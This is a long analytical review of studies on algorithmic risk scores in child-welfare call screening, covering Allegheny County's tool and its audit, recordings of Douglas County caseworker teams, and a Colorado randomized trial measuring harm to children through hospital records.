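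But the county was removing fewer children in general. Among abuse reports, the article's figures imply that removals within six months fell by about a quarter for white families and a fifth for Black families. Missed cases fell by 22% and 11%, so they may have declined only because removals did. (The abuse records start in 2015, so the periods don't match exactly.)

The figures on needless investigations are more convincing. Investigations that confirmed none of the allegations fell from 21.7% to 17.8% of white referrals and from 24.8% to 20.2% of Black referrals. Although this share rose among abuse reports, screeners seem to have become better at choosing which families to investigate, as the 2019 evaluation also suggested.

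### The 2023 audit and the county's position

An audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit research organization, raised objections that these comparisons don't address. In the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, published in 2023, the auditors argue that technical choices in the AFST worked as policy decisions. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both organizations, lists three of their concerns:

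- **Risk by association.** The score uses records about everyone named in the referral, so one person's history can raise the score for a whole household.
- **Too much data.** The tool draws on behavioural health records, which often reveal a disability.
- **No way to amend the past.** A parent can't remove an old record that still counts against the family.

The tool uses the highest score in the household, so a family with four children has four chances to receive a high score. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that referrals about Black families tend to involve more children, so using the highest score probably widens the racial gap in the scores that screeners see.

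The disability concern was the most serious legally. According to HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, the tool flagged people who had used county mental health services for conditions such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The auditors wrote that such inputs cast "permanent suspicion" on parents. HRDAG concluded that the tool could discriminate against disabled parents, which is a weaker claim than that it had caused the county to remove their children. (HRDAG also lists race among the inputs, but the tool doesn't use race.)

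The county's 2024 review responds to similar criticism without mentioning the audit. It stresses that staff can always override the score and that investigators never see it. It also argues that the usual alternative, a checklist that workers fill in by hand, is less accurate. In a California study led by Putnam-Hornstein, 74.9% of the children whom a similar model ranked in the riskiest 7% later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group picked by a checklist.

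This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers checklists, but it doesn't address the auditors' concern. A county may be wrong to hold a record of mental health treatment against a parent, even if that record predicts removal very well. Families also can't easily contest a score they never see. Dalton told the Associated Press that showing parents their scores might discourage them from seeking help, while two Colorado counties planned to share their scores with parents.

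### Later versions and current use

The county replaced the first version in November 2018. The new model dropped the re-referral prediction, stopped using welfare benefits as an input, and added birth records. The county adjusted it in January 2019 after a change in the available data, and introduced a third version in July 2019.

The rules around the score changed too. As the county described them in 2024, there were two default decisions:

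- **High-risk protocol.** This works like the earlier mandatory label, with the same cutoff of 18, and applies only if the household includes a child under 16.
- **Low-risk protocol.** If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is to close the referral. A screener can investigate anyway without special approval.

In both cases the screen shows the name of the protocol instead of a number. When the low-risk rule began in November 2018, its limits were much narrower. It required a score below 10 and no child under 12, and it initially covered about 4% of referrals. The county widened it in October 2019. In early 2019, a screener handling a referral for a family with an eight-year-old and a score of 11 would have seen the number and decided without a default. A year later, the screener would have seen "low risk" and a default to close the referral.

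Most of the research described here predates the wider rule, so it offers little evidence of how often screeners now override a default to close. In 2021, Cheng and colleagues saw one screener who planned to do so because a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's mental health medication and there had been a similar report before.

The AFST was still in use in 2026, according to the county's page on the tool. The latest version that Rittenhouse and colleagues described in July of that year was still the third.

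## Douglas County, Colorado: what caseworkers said on seeing the score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) is based on recordings of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, as they opened a risk score and decided how to respond. In Allegheny County, researchers interviewed screeners years after the decisions they were studying. The Douglas County caseworkers nearly always kept the decision they had already made.

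### A decision first, then a score

Douglas County is a wealthy, fast-growing suburb of Denver with the lowest poverty rate in Colorado. In 2017 it asked the researchers behind Allegheny's tool to build a similar one. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes the result, the Douglas County Decision Aide, which gives each referral a ventile score for the chance that a child will enter care within two years. As in Allegheny County, the team sees the score of the highest-scoring child.

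The developers first scored past referrals from January 2016 to April 2017. Staff had investigated 46% of the children with a score of 1, and only 0.3% of those children entered care within two years. Staff had screened out more than 40% of the children with a score of 20, and 27% of those children were referred again and entered care within two years.

About 85% of referrals go to a RED team (short for "read, evaluate, direct"), a group of at least one supervisor and two caseworkers whose members change daily. Each morning the teams work through the previous day's referrals. They look up the family's child-protection and court records, read the new report, and discuss it until they agree. A team with access to the tool then opens the score and considers whether to change its decision. The score comes almost entirely from older records and does not consider the current allegation.

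The county had considered showing the score first, which could save time and reduce confirmation bias. But staff worried that teams seeing a high score would investigate without further thought. The county tried both orders in a four-week pilot and chose to show the score last.

About three months before the launch, staff had also practised on real past referrals. They made a decision, saw the score, reconsidered, and then learned what had happened to the family. They strongly agreed that the scores helped them look beyond the allegation and think more critically. Their answers turned out to be a poor guide to how teams would behave, perhaps because the exercise let staff see when the score had picked up something they had missed, whereas in a real meeting nobody knows yet whether the score is right.

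### What the recordings cover

The county videotaped 52 meetings soon after it introduced the tool in February 2019. The 41 usable recordings cover 207 referrals. Only some of the teams could see the score, and the article describes the scored referrals simply as a subset of the 207.

Research assistants transcribed the meetings and timed each stage. On average, a team spent 12 minutes on a referral, including about three on the family's records, four and a half on the new report and three on the initial discussion. The researchers grouped caseworkers' remarks into themes they drew from the transcripts, not from a list made beforehand. They did the grouping twice, independently, and resolved the differences.

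The caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings, which may have made them more careful. The researchers also couldn't follow individual speakers from one meeting to the next, so ten sceptical remarks might have come from ten caseworkers or from two.

### Confirmation, indifference and explanation

When a score matched the team's decision, caseworkers took it as confirmation and moved on. After the team had decided to close a referral, one caseworker said that the low score "sounds about right." Eiermann and colleagues found no case of anyone questioning a score that matched the team's decision.

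Caseworkers dismissed scores in the middle of the range as uninformative. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant. The screen also showed the predicted chance of placement at every score, but nobody discussed these percentages. They were below 5% for scores under 9 and reached 35% at a score of 20.

A score of 12 was fairly high for Douglas County, because the developers set the 20 steps using families from across the Denver area, and the county's families tend to score lower. But most children with a 12 would not enter care. The county had set no cutoff, so caseworkers had no way to turn this information into a decision.

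Caseworkers had most to say when the score disagreed with them. They usually explained the disagreement in one of three ways:

- **Old history.** One team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the earlier concerns were "from the past" and the county had already investigated them.
- **Too much weight on one factor.** Another team thought a score was too high "probably because of the alcohol", although the parents had reportedly been sober for two weeks.
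- **Missing context.** A third team thought a score reflected old allegations against a biological parent with whom the child didn't stay overnight, rather than the step-parent in the child's current home.

Screeners in Allegheny County gave similar explanations in interviews. Many of these explanations are reasonable, but the Douglas County caseworkers applied them selectively. A low score that supports closing a referral also doesn't account for the current allegation, but nobody in the recordings objected to that.

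### Were the explanations right?

The developers' report lists the kinds of information among the model's 460 inputs, and readers can use that list to check what caseworkers believed about the score.

| Caseworkers' belief | What the model used |
|---|---|
| The score depends heavily on past contact with child protection | Correct: 155 inputs cover this history |
| It ignores what the caller has just reported | Largely correct: 26 inputs describe the current referral, such as how many children it names, but not the alleged harm |
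| It counts parents' criminal records | Wrong |
| It is especially sensitive to parents' drinking | Doubtful: the list has no separate entry for alcohol, though earlier referrals might reflect it |
| It is especially sensitive to abuse of young children | Partly plausible: the model used children's ages, but not the current allegation |

The mistake about criminal records affected how caseworkers interpreted individual scores. One guessed that a score was "probably low" because the only thing on record was a drink-driving charge, which wasn't in the model's data. Others expected high scores for parents with long criminal histories. The teams had court records in front of them during the same meeting, so they may have assumed the model used them too. Their three-hour training had covered where the score came from (child-welfare and public-benefit records), but some caseworkers admitted they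 hadn't read the training materials.

Public benefits accounted for 218 of the inputs, nearly half, yet they don't appear among the caseworkers' explanations that Eiermann and colleagues report. Benefits didn't necessarily have the most influence on the score, because the model used lasso regression, which gives many inputs a weight of zero. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) report in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* that most of the predictive power of a similar model in another county came from child-welfare history. The caseworkers were therefore probably right that history drove the score, even when they were wrong about the details.

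Teams gave some reasons that were unrelated to the accuracy of the prediction. They defended four decisions to close a referral by pointing out that the family already had a social worker or that the parents had been referred to a substance-abuse counsellor. The state's rules allowed staff to deal with new concerns as part of an assessment already under way.

### The two decisions that changed

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the outcome. In the first, a team had decided to close a referral about physical abuse because important information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, one caseworker urged the others to take the uncertainty seriously, since nobody could rule out that abuse had caused the child's cuts. In the second, a team had closed a referral about sexual abuse because the child already had another open referral. The score was 20, and a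 caseworker said, "I don't feel comfortable." The team contacted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a single investigation.

In both cases, a high score led a team to do more. No team dropped a planned investigation because of a low score. Caseworkers may have feared missing a child in danger more than investigating needlessly, but the county's procedures also encouraged investigation. When a team wanted to close a high-scoring referral, managers planned to review it soon after the team's decision. They planned to review low-scoring referrals that a team had investigated only periodically. In one meeting, caseworkers worried that a supervisor might reverse their decision to close a referral "because of the score".

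The team changed its decision in two of the 207 referrals, but in most of the referrals the score could not have changed the decision, because there was no score or it agreed with the team. If half of the referrals had a score, and the score conflicted with the team's decision in a third of those, there would have been about 35 conflicts, and the team would have changed its mind in 6% of them. Agreement with the score would have risen by about two percentage points across all the scored referrals. That is a small increase, but it is about a third of the one that the PSA produced in Dane County.

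### What the regression can show

Eiermann and colleagues also used a logistic regression to test whether teams were more likely to investigate referrals with higher scores. The coefficient was −0.02 per point, with a standard error of 0.04, so there was no significant association. They take this to confirm that the scores rarely led caseworkers to reconsider.

The sample is too small to support much of a conclusion. The 95% range for the coefficient runs from about −0.10 to +0.06. If teams investigated half of the referrals with a score of 3, a coefficient of +0.06 would mean they investigated about 70% of those with a score of 18, while −0.10 would mean they investigated fewer than 20%.

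The regression also doesn't test whether seeing the score changed anyone's decision, because investigations can be more common at higher scores even when nobody has seen the scores. The fair comparison is with decisions made before the tool existed. In the developers' figures for 2016–17, the share of children investigated rose from 46% at a score of 1 to just under 60% at a score of 20, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.03. So the recordings are compatible both with no change and with decisions that followed the score about twice as closely as before.

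The caseworkers' comments are better evidence because they show directly that caseworkers often saw a conflicting score, discussed it and kept their decision. But the comments can't show how often a score influenced them without anyone mentioning it.

### The randomized trial

The recordings were part of a larger randomized trial by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who also worked on the study of the recordings. Each morning, an administrator used an online randomizer to choose which of that day's teams would see scores, while the other teams worked as before.

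The teams' members changed daily, so the same caseworker might have a score one day and not the next. What caseworkers learned from the scores could therefore affect how they handled cases without them, as in the Wisconsin and Utah trials.

The trial's results, published in 2025, were modest. Eiermann and colleagues report suggestive evidence that teams with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals. These teams were no less likely than the others to close low-risk referrals. The results fit the recordings, in which both changes were towards investigation.

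A 2023 working paper from the trial, as summarised by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, estimated that the tool cut the time spent on each referral by about 5%, or a little over half a minute of a 12-minute discussion. The saving is surprising, since the teams opened the score only after their usual discussion. A score that matched their view may have helped them finish sooner, or they may have discussed the referral less because they knew a score was coming. The paper also found that staff relied less on the score when they had better information from other sources.

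The trial could not show whether the tool made children safer, because serious harm is too rare. In the developers' data, which covered the Denver area and Larimer County, about 0.4% of child referrals were followed more than 60 days later by a severe, near-fatal or fatal incident. In a trial with 5,000 children in each group, about 22 in each would suffer such an incident. Even if using the score prevented a quarter of the incidents in one group, the difference of five or six could easily be due to chance. Douglas County's families were also at lower risk than most.

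More common outcomes, such as removals, have the same problem as in Allegheny County because they reflect the agency's decisions as well as harm to children. Hospital records depend less on what the agency does. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used them for a trial in another Colorado county.

The pandemic made follow-up even harder. The trial was meant to last a year from February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*, so the two years after most referrals included the school closures of 2020. Schools had made 23% of the county's reports, and with fewer teachers seeing children, some harm would have gone unreported. The closures should have affected both groups equally, but fewer reports would make any difference between them harder to detect. RED teams also moved to virtual meetings during the pandemic, so the recordings may not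 reflect how the teams used the score later.

### Did showing the score last make it easier to dismiss?

Douglas County teams opened the score after several colleagues had agreed on a decision aloud. Changing that decision meant reopening the discussion while other referrals were waiting. Caseworkers would naturally look for faults in a score that didn't match their decision, and the selective criticism in the recordings is consistent with them defending it.

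But the order can't be the whole explanation, because Allegheny's screeners also rated each family before they ran the tool, and their decisions still moved towards the score. Unlike Allegheny, Douglas County attached no mandatory label or recommendation to its score, so a team could disagree with a 19 without overriding official advice.

A trial in Northampton County gave supervisors the score alongside the usual case records. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo report in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* that among 4,752 child referrals, access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest risk. This is what one would expect if an earlier score has more influence. However, the supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, not screening hotline calls, and the counties may differ in other ways.

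Haim and Vaithianathan studied RED teams in a large western county where teams could see the score in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. The county told the teams to treat the score as additional information, apparently without requiring them to wait until the end. Even so, the effects were modest and faded over time. Access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk referrals but had no effect on higher-risk ones, the reverse of the pattern in Douglas County. The comparison is weak because the researchers lacked precise records of which earlier referrals had gone to morning or afternoon meetings. Vaithianathan also led the development of the Douglas County tool.

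Researchers could test directly whether the order matters by randomly assigning teams to see the score first, last or not at all. If it does, teams that see the score first should follow it more closely, including when it falls in the middle of the range. If caseworkers dismiss scores mainly because they find them uninformative, the order should make little difference. Some teams that see the score could also receive a recommendation with it, to test whether the lack of one kept caseworkers from following the score.

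Such a trial would need about 350 referrals scoring 18 to 20 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share investigated. These referrals make up at most about 15% of the total in Douglas County, so a trial with two groups would need at least 4,700 referrals overall. The real number would be higher, because referrals handled by the same team are likely to have similar outcomes.

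Closer agreement with the score would not necessarily be an improvement, so researchers would also need to record the meetings and check whether teams that saw the score first still read the report as carefully. They could also check whether those teams still noticed when a referral's score was high because of a parent who no longer lived with the child.

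## A large Colorado county: a trial that measured harm to children

*Better Together?*, in its February 2026 version, describes a randomized trial in which child-welfare teams could see a risk score for some families and not for others. Children in families whose scores were visible later made fewer hospital visits of the kinds that suggest abuse or neglect. Teams did not investigate more families when they could see the scores, and their decisions did not match the scores more closely. If this result holds up, scores can improve decisions without increasing how closely decisions match them, which is what most of the other studies measured.

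### The county, the score and the two groups

The county is one of the largest in Colorado. Its population is 92% white and somewhat richer than the national average. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five workers decide which of the latest referrals to investigate. They investigate about 30%, compared with about 50% nationally.

The Centre for Social Data Analytics, which also developed the AFST and the smaller Douglas County tool, built the score. Like Douglas County's, it is a ventile score, from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance of removal from home within two years. The prediction uses mainly the household's past records rather than the current allegation. The predicted chance of removal is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at a score of 20.

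In this county, someone read out the caller's report, opened the score and shared it with the others, and the team then talked until everyone agreed. Teams in Douglas County opened the score only after deciding. Managers here encouraged teams to look at the score but didn't require it, and the county attached no recommendation to it. The training also warned against deciding by the score alone. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history. A child with a long history may score 20, but the team should not investigate if the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect.

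The trial ran from November 1, 2020, to March 29, 2022. Software assigned each household to a group the first time someone reported it, and the household was meant to stay in that group. Keeping households in the same group mattered because callers reported 42% of the children again during the trial. In Douglas County, where an administrator randomized teams each day, the same family could have a score one month and not the next.

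A coding error overwrote the group assignments of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills left out. An attempted repair in March 2021 introduced another error, which affected children with no recorded mother. The software assigned each sibling separately, then moved the whole family into the score group if any sibling had been assigned to it. Three such siblings therefore had a one in eight chance of staying in the control group, instead of one in two. Grimon and Mills adjust for the number of siblings in these families. Another 80 children moved from the control group to the score group during the trial.

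The final sample has 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. The two groups were similar in their recorded characteristics, including earlier hospital visits. Teams wrote down the score for 73% of the children who had one available, and may have looked at it more often. The main results compare all children in the two groups, whether or not the team looked at the score.

### Why hospital records?

Removals reflect the agency's decisions as well as harm to children. If researchers used removals to measure harm, a tool that helped workers rescue more children could look harmful. New referrals depend on whether a teacher or neighbour notices something and calls.

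Hospital visits depend on someone seeking care, but hospital staff didn't know which families were in which group. Colorado's hospital association linked the children to records from across the state, up to June 2022. Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of visit:

- emergency, urgent or trauma visits
- visits for an injury
- emergency visits that ordinary care might have prevented, such as some asthma attacks, which can be a sign of neglect
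- exposure to drugs or other substances
- visits for which the hospital recorded maltreatment
- intentional injuries, including assault and self-harm

The researchers ignored the first 30 days after the referral, because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for an old problem. They then combined the six counts into a harm index, weighting each equally after adjusting for how much it varies. The index averages 0 in the control group, and one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely children's scores vary.

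### Fewer hospital visits, with a wide margin of error

The table gives the two main results, with 95% ranges calculated from the published 90% ranges. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

| Outcome | Change with the score | 95% range | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | −0.050 | −0.099 to −0.001 | 0.046 |
| Injury visits per 100 children | −3.4 | −7.1 to +0.3 | 0.068 |

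The second row shows that injury visits fell by 21%, from about 16 per 100 children to about 13. The fall in the harm index was narrowly significant at the usual 5% level, while the fall in injuries narrowly missed it. Children placed in foster care had a harm index about 0.5 higher than other children, so the average fall in the index was about a tenth of that gap.

The most striking result concerns the 1% of children with the highest harm index, who include over half of those with hospital-confirmed maltreatment. About two-thirds fewer children reached this level when teams had the score. Given the group sizes, that is roughly 33 children in the control group and 14 in the slightly larger score group. Grimon and Mills had not registered this outcome in advance, so it deserves less weight than its size suggests.

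The average result may depend on the same few children. If those in the top 1% average five standard deviations above the mean, a one-percentage-point drop in their share would lower the overall average by 0.05 standard deviations, which is the entire effect. When Grimon and Mills counted whether a child had each kind of visit, rather than how many, the fall was smaller and could easily be due to chance. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from fewer children having repeated visits, and different outcomes for a handful of children could have changed the conclusion.

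The researchers registered their plans in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), where economists record plans for randomized trials. The first plan listed some hospital outcomes, such as broken bones, among many other outcomes, including removals and school test scores. The researchers added a detailed list of hospital outcomes in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the linked records. That list includes the components of the harm index but not the formula for combining them. Four other ways of combining the number of visits gave p-values from 0.045 to 0.100, so the result doesn't depend on one formula, though its statistical significance is always borderline.

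Total hospital visits hardly changed, and neither did lower-priority visits, which would probably have fallen if parents had been avoiding hospitals for fear of another report. The trial detected no effect on new referrals or removals.

### The same number of investigations, but different children

Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they could see the score, and they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see it. An earlier draft reported a change in how investigations varied with the score, but Grimon and Mills traced this change to 544 children whose referrals went to an overflow group that didn't use the tool, and have since removed those children from the sample.

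If the score helped, it must have changed which children teams chose to investigate among those with similar scores. Suppose two children both score 17, and the team has time to investigate only one. The first has old reports about a parent who has moved out, and the second has a new bruise and a new adult in the home. Investigating the second child instead of the first doesn't change the investigation rate or how it varies with the score, but it may prevent an injury.

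Grimon and Mills looked for such a switch in four ways.

| Measure | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Later harm index of children not investigated | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Investigated children found to have an injury | 6% | 11% |
| Past harm index, investigated children minus others (scores 16–20 only) | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Predicted harm index, investigated children minus others | −0.04 | +0.03 |

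The changes in the second and third rows are significant at the 5% level, and those in the first and fourth only at the 10% level.

Grimon and Mills prefer the first measure. Randomization should make the two groups equally risky before anyone intervenes. If the children whom teams don't investigate do better in one group, teams must have been better at identifying the safe children in that group. But this test uses the same hospital outcomes as the main result. If the score group happened to contain fewer children who would be badly hurt, it would show less harm both overall and among children not investigated.

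The other three measures don't have this problem, because they don't use later hospital visits in the trial as the outcome. Investigators recorded the injuries in the second row themselves, and the score wasn't part of their normal work. The third row covers hospital visits before the referral, which the teams couldn't see. Without the score, high-scoring children whom teams investigated had less past harm than those they left alone. With it, the two were about level. The fourth row uses a prediction of hospital harm based on everything known before the referral, and again the change is from slightly bad targeting to roughly neutral. (Teams were applying state rules about allegations, so nobody should expect their choices to match hospital risk closely.)

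These tests make better targeting plausible, but the size of the benefit is harder to explain. About 70% of children were not investigated, and their harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the score. If the score and control groups really were equally risky overall, the investigated 30% in the score group must have been at risk of about 0.14 more harm than the investigated children in the control group. Their actual harm was about 0.03 lower, so investigations in the score group would have had to prevent an extra 0.17 standard deviations of harm per investigated child, about a third of the gap between foster children and others. That is possible if a visit and the services that follow greatly help the right families, but the trial didn't randomize investigations, so it can't show this directly.

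### Did the score free up attention?

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what the caller had just reported. In their account, it also helped that the developers had left the current allegation out of the score, because workers knew they had to add that information themselves.

The evidence comes from the notes that teams typed during their discussions. A language model sorted notes from about 11,000 referrals into 131 topics, which could be used to predict whether a team had the score only slightly better than chance (AUC of about 0.55). When teams had the score, the share of children's notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59% to about 63% (p = 0.059). The share with words about time, such as "prior", "new" and "sober", rose from 65% to about 69% (p = 0.039).

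The word counts fit the explanation but are weak evidence for it. The list of time words covers both the past and the present, so the increase could mean that teams talked more about old reports, perhaps just to make sense of the score. A more direct test would count words about the severity of the current allegation, such as signs of an injury, which the researchers had named in the AEA RCT Registry as a particular interest. Discussions also took about a minute less out of 20, but that difference could be due to chance.

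The benefits were concentrated in complicated referrals. Harm fell among children whose notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", those whose cases took at least 15 minutes, and those with a recent worrying hospital visit. It barely changed among other children. This pattern fits the idea that the score relieved overloaded workers. But all three groups also had more harm to begin with, and the other children would have had few hospital visits for the tool to prevent.

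Another possibility is that teams considered whom a visit would help, not just who was at risk. A child might score 19 because of problems that several earlier investigations had failed to fix, while a child with a 12 might be in a new crisis that a caseworker could resolve. This would explain why decisions improved without following the scores more closely, and it resembles Imai and colleagues' argument about bail. The trial can't distinguish this explanation from the one about attention. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded workers to think about family history.

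According to the AEA RCT Registry, the original plan could have provided some evidence on this. Teams would have seen a score with an explanation for one group of families and only the explanation for another. The trial's implementing partner asked the researchers to drop both groups for practical reasons.

### Small groups and large claims about disparities

According to the abstract, the tool reduced harm "especially among disadvantaged groups" and reduced surveillance of Black children. The estimates behind the first claim are imprecise. The table shows how much higher each group's harm index was than other children's, and how much of that gap the score removed.

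| Group | Children in group | Gap without the score | Estimated reduction in gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 170 | 0.38 | 62% | 0.546 |
| Hispanic children | 816 | 0.18 | 82% | 0.164 |
| Girls | 2,452 | 0.09 | 80% | 0.101 |
| Families on food assistance | 2,977 | 0.11 | 55% | 0.172 |

All four estimates point towards smaller gaps, but none is statistically significant. Grimon and Mills have corrected an error in an earlier draft's joint test of the four changes. The results give some reassurance that the score didn't make these gaps much worse, at least for the three larger groups. For Black children, the trial provides almost no evidence about harm either way.

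The evidence on investigations is a little stronger. When teams didn't have the score, they investigated Black children about 19 percentage points more often than other children with the same score. This gap was 13 points smaller when teams had the score, but the difference could be due to chance. Among children with below-median scores, the gap fell from 43 points to about two (permutation p = 0.030). Among those with higher scores, it stayed at about 11 points.

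The estimated fall of 40 points is probably too large. Splitting 170 children by group and by high or low score leaves an average of about 43 in each part, and the 95% range for the fall runs from about five to 75 points. The result is not statistically significant in the analysis the researchers registered in advance, which uses the full 1–20 score instead of splitting it at the median. It also loses significance when they add information about race from hospital records. The researchers detected no rise in harm among Black children who escaped investigation, but with a sample this small, they could have detected only a very large one.

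### Could the algorithm have done better alone?

The trial did not require teams to follow the score, and state law would not have allowed such a requirement. Grimon and Mills therefore simulated a county that investigates only the 30% of children with the highest scores. They started with the control group, where workers had decided without the tool, and sorted the children into four cells.

| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
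|---|---|---|
| **Workers investigated** | Use the actual outcome | Assume the child would have been no worse off without an investigation |
| **Workers did not** | Subtract an assumed benefit from the actual harm | Use the actual outcome |

The assumption in the top right cell favours the algorithm, because it means the algorithm can drop any of the workers' investigations without hurting a child. Nobody knows how much an investigation helps, so the researchers tried a range of values for the benefit in the bottom left cell. They assumed the same benefit for every child, but never let harm fall below zero hospital visits.

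When benefits were set at realistic levels, the real teams with the score did slightly better than this favourable version of the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the assumptions favoured the algorithm, even a tie is a good sign for the teams. However, the main result is uncertain, and if luck explains part of the fall in harm, it also explains part of the teams' advantage. The conclusion in *Better Together?* that people and algorithm together would outperform automation is therefore too strong for harm.

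The simulation is more reliable on who would be investigated, because that requires no assumptions about benefits. Using the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers' decisions made without it. Similarly, in the Allegheny County simulation, the algorithm alone would have produced a larger racial gap than workers did.

In the second exercise, Grimon and Mills considered whether the county should have made investigation compulsory above some score, as Allegheny County did by default from 18 upwards. They looked at children who scored 20 but whom teams chose not to investigate. In the control group, these children later had a harm index almost 0.6 above average, so a compulsory rule could have led to investigations for some children who were later badly harmed. When teams had the score, the index was only about 0.1 above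 average, so the children they chose not to investigate were nearly as safe as the average child in the trial.

This result suggests that seeing a high score helped teams identify which high-scoring children they could safely decide not to investigate. If so, requiring an investigation above a set score would add many investigations and prevent little harm. But the difference between the two groups has a p-value of 0.070 and is based on a small part of the sample. Low average harm also doesn't prove that investigations would have been useless, because a few of these children might have benefited a great deal. The result gives a county with a similar tool and similar teams a reason to hesitate before adding such a requirement. It is less relevant to places where workers ignore the score or see it only after deciding.

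Grimon and Mills also simulated a decision-maker who knew in advance which children would suffer the most harm and investigated those children. Nobody could know this in practice, but such a decision-maker would have done better than the real teams if investigations prevent a lot of harm. Richer data or a better model might achieve some of that improvement.

### Who ran the trial, and what would confirm it

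The tool's developers were substantially involved in the trial. They supplied the scores and the record of each family's group, and the coding errors came from the trial's implementing partner. The study is part of a wider research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, the AFST's lead developers. The AEA RCT Registry once listed an investigator from Auckland University of Technology, where the developers are based, but that entry was gone by September 2022. Grimon and Mills work at other universities, and their main outcome came from hospitals, which the developers could not influence. That makes the trial more independent than an evaluation based only on the agency's own records, though a repeat by people with no link to the developers would be more convincing.

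Other studies of similar tools offer only partial support. In the Northampton County trial, Baron and colleagues found that access to a score reduced later maltreatment referrals, without evidence that it widened racial disparities. But staff there stepped in more often for the children at highest risk, which is how a score ordinarily works, whereas Grimon and Mills describe a different mechanism. Haim and Vaithianathan report mixed results on later referrals. In one comparison, children were about three percentage points less likely to be reported again within two years when teams used the score, and in another they were about five points more likely. Teams chose when to use the score, so neither figure isolates its effect.

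The financial case for trying again is strong. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years, and Grimon and Mills use $62,500 as a low estimate of what the public pays for each maltreated child in health care, special education and criminal justice. Preventing five cases would therefore cover the tool's cost. They estimate about 20 prevented cases, but that figure comes from the unregistered result for the top 1% of children, many of whom may already have been maltreated before the trial.

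The first trial had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of the size it reported, and trials with such a low chance tend to overestimate an effect when they find one. A repeat would need to be larger. With the same variation between children, it would need about 9,000 children to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.05 in the harm index, or about 36,000 if the true effect is half that size.

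StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reports that the federal Administration for Children and Families is funding three-year pilots in eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee Creek Nation. The pilots were due to begin on September 30, 2026, and may provide new data. Some will use predictive models to sort hotline calls, and all must evaluate their results. Each grant is only about $600,000, but several jurisdictions could together reach the necessary sample size if they randomized access to the score and agreed on one hospital-based measure of harm before they started.
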